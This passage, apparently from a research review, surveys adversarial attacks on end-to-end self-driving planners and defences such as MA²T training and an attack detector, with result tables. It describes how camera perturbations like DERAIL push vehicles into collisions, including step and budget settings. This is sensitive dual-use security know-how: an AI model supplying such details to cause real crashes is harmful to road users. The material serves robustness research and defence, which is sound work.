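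The test attacks may have been weak because they raised the total loss, which doesn't necessarily make the planned path worse. When Zhang and colleagues added perturbations inside UniAD and chose them all to raise the planning loss, MA²T cut the error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a drop from about 6 metres without the defence to 2.5 metres with it. An outside attacker couldn't normally change signals inside the network, but the result suggests that the choice of loss matters a lot.

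### Closed-loop driving tests

Zhang and colleagues then ran both models in CARLA. The simulator's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Under one version of the rules, a car that completes 80% of its route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34.

| Measure | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | MA²T, attacked |
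|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| UniAD, successful emergency braking | 14.5% | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| VAD, driving score | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| VAD, successful emergency braking | 14.5% | 0% | 11.8% |

The attack barely affected UniAD's driving score, so MA²T had little to recover. VAD's recovery looks much larger, but the paper's text gives its defended score as 26.9 instead of 35.4, which would make the gain only about one point. The attack was also a universal perturbation, a far weaker test than an attack computed for each frame.

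In other closed-loop tests, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026, *AD²*) attacked the camera images of two undefended models on a 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA. They blurred the images, added coloured stripes or inserted ghost objects. The models' driving scores fell by up to 99%, even though their other sensors worked normally. They propose a separate network that detects attacks by comparing images from three cameras and across consecutive frames, so that the car can stop safely. They trained it to recognise the same three attacks, so it might miss new ones.

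### Attacking the driving decision

Later attacks target the vehicle's behaviour more directly. *UniAda* (2026) uses a universal perturbation to disrupt steering and acceleration together, and adjusts the weight of each objective during the attack. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best. Its attack, DERAIL, pushes the chosen path forward into traffic, sideways off the road or towards sudden braking. It changes only the front camera's image, using 20 steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8.

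The table compares its collision rates, in per cent, with the more harmful of two attacks that raise a training loss:

| Planner | No attack | Attack on a training loss | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 21.0 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 29.8 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

An attack on a training loss barely changed GTRS-Dense's collision rate, while DERAIL more than tripled it. DERAIL's objectives conflict slightly, since removing the braking term in a smaller test raised GTRS-DP's collision rate from 66.5% to 70.9%.

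In principle, adversarial training could help more directly here than against printed commands or false distances. A developer could train against DERAIL's objectives as well as the usual losses. Bouzidi and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained planner. They recommend a separate safety check between the planner's choice and the vehicle's controls. Training would also take a lot of computation. With MA²T, one pass through the data for UniAD takes a full day on a machine with eight large graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary driving models, so nobody yet knows whether a robust backbone would help planners as much as it helped detectors.

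In driving research, "adversarial training" can also mean training against hostile vehicles, with no changes to the images. *CAT* (2023) trains a driving model in simulated traffic where other vehicles take dangerous paths. This addresses a weakness, since UniAD and VAD both drove much worse among hostile vehicles in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025). *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) designs dangerous scenes for a particular planner and retrains only its planning layers. The layers that process the camera images stay fixed, so this training can't make them less sensitive to altered pixels.
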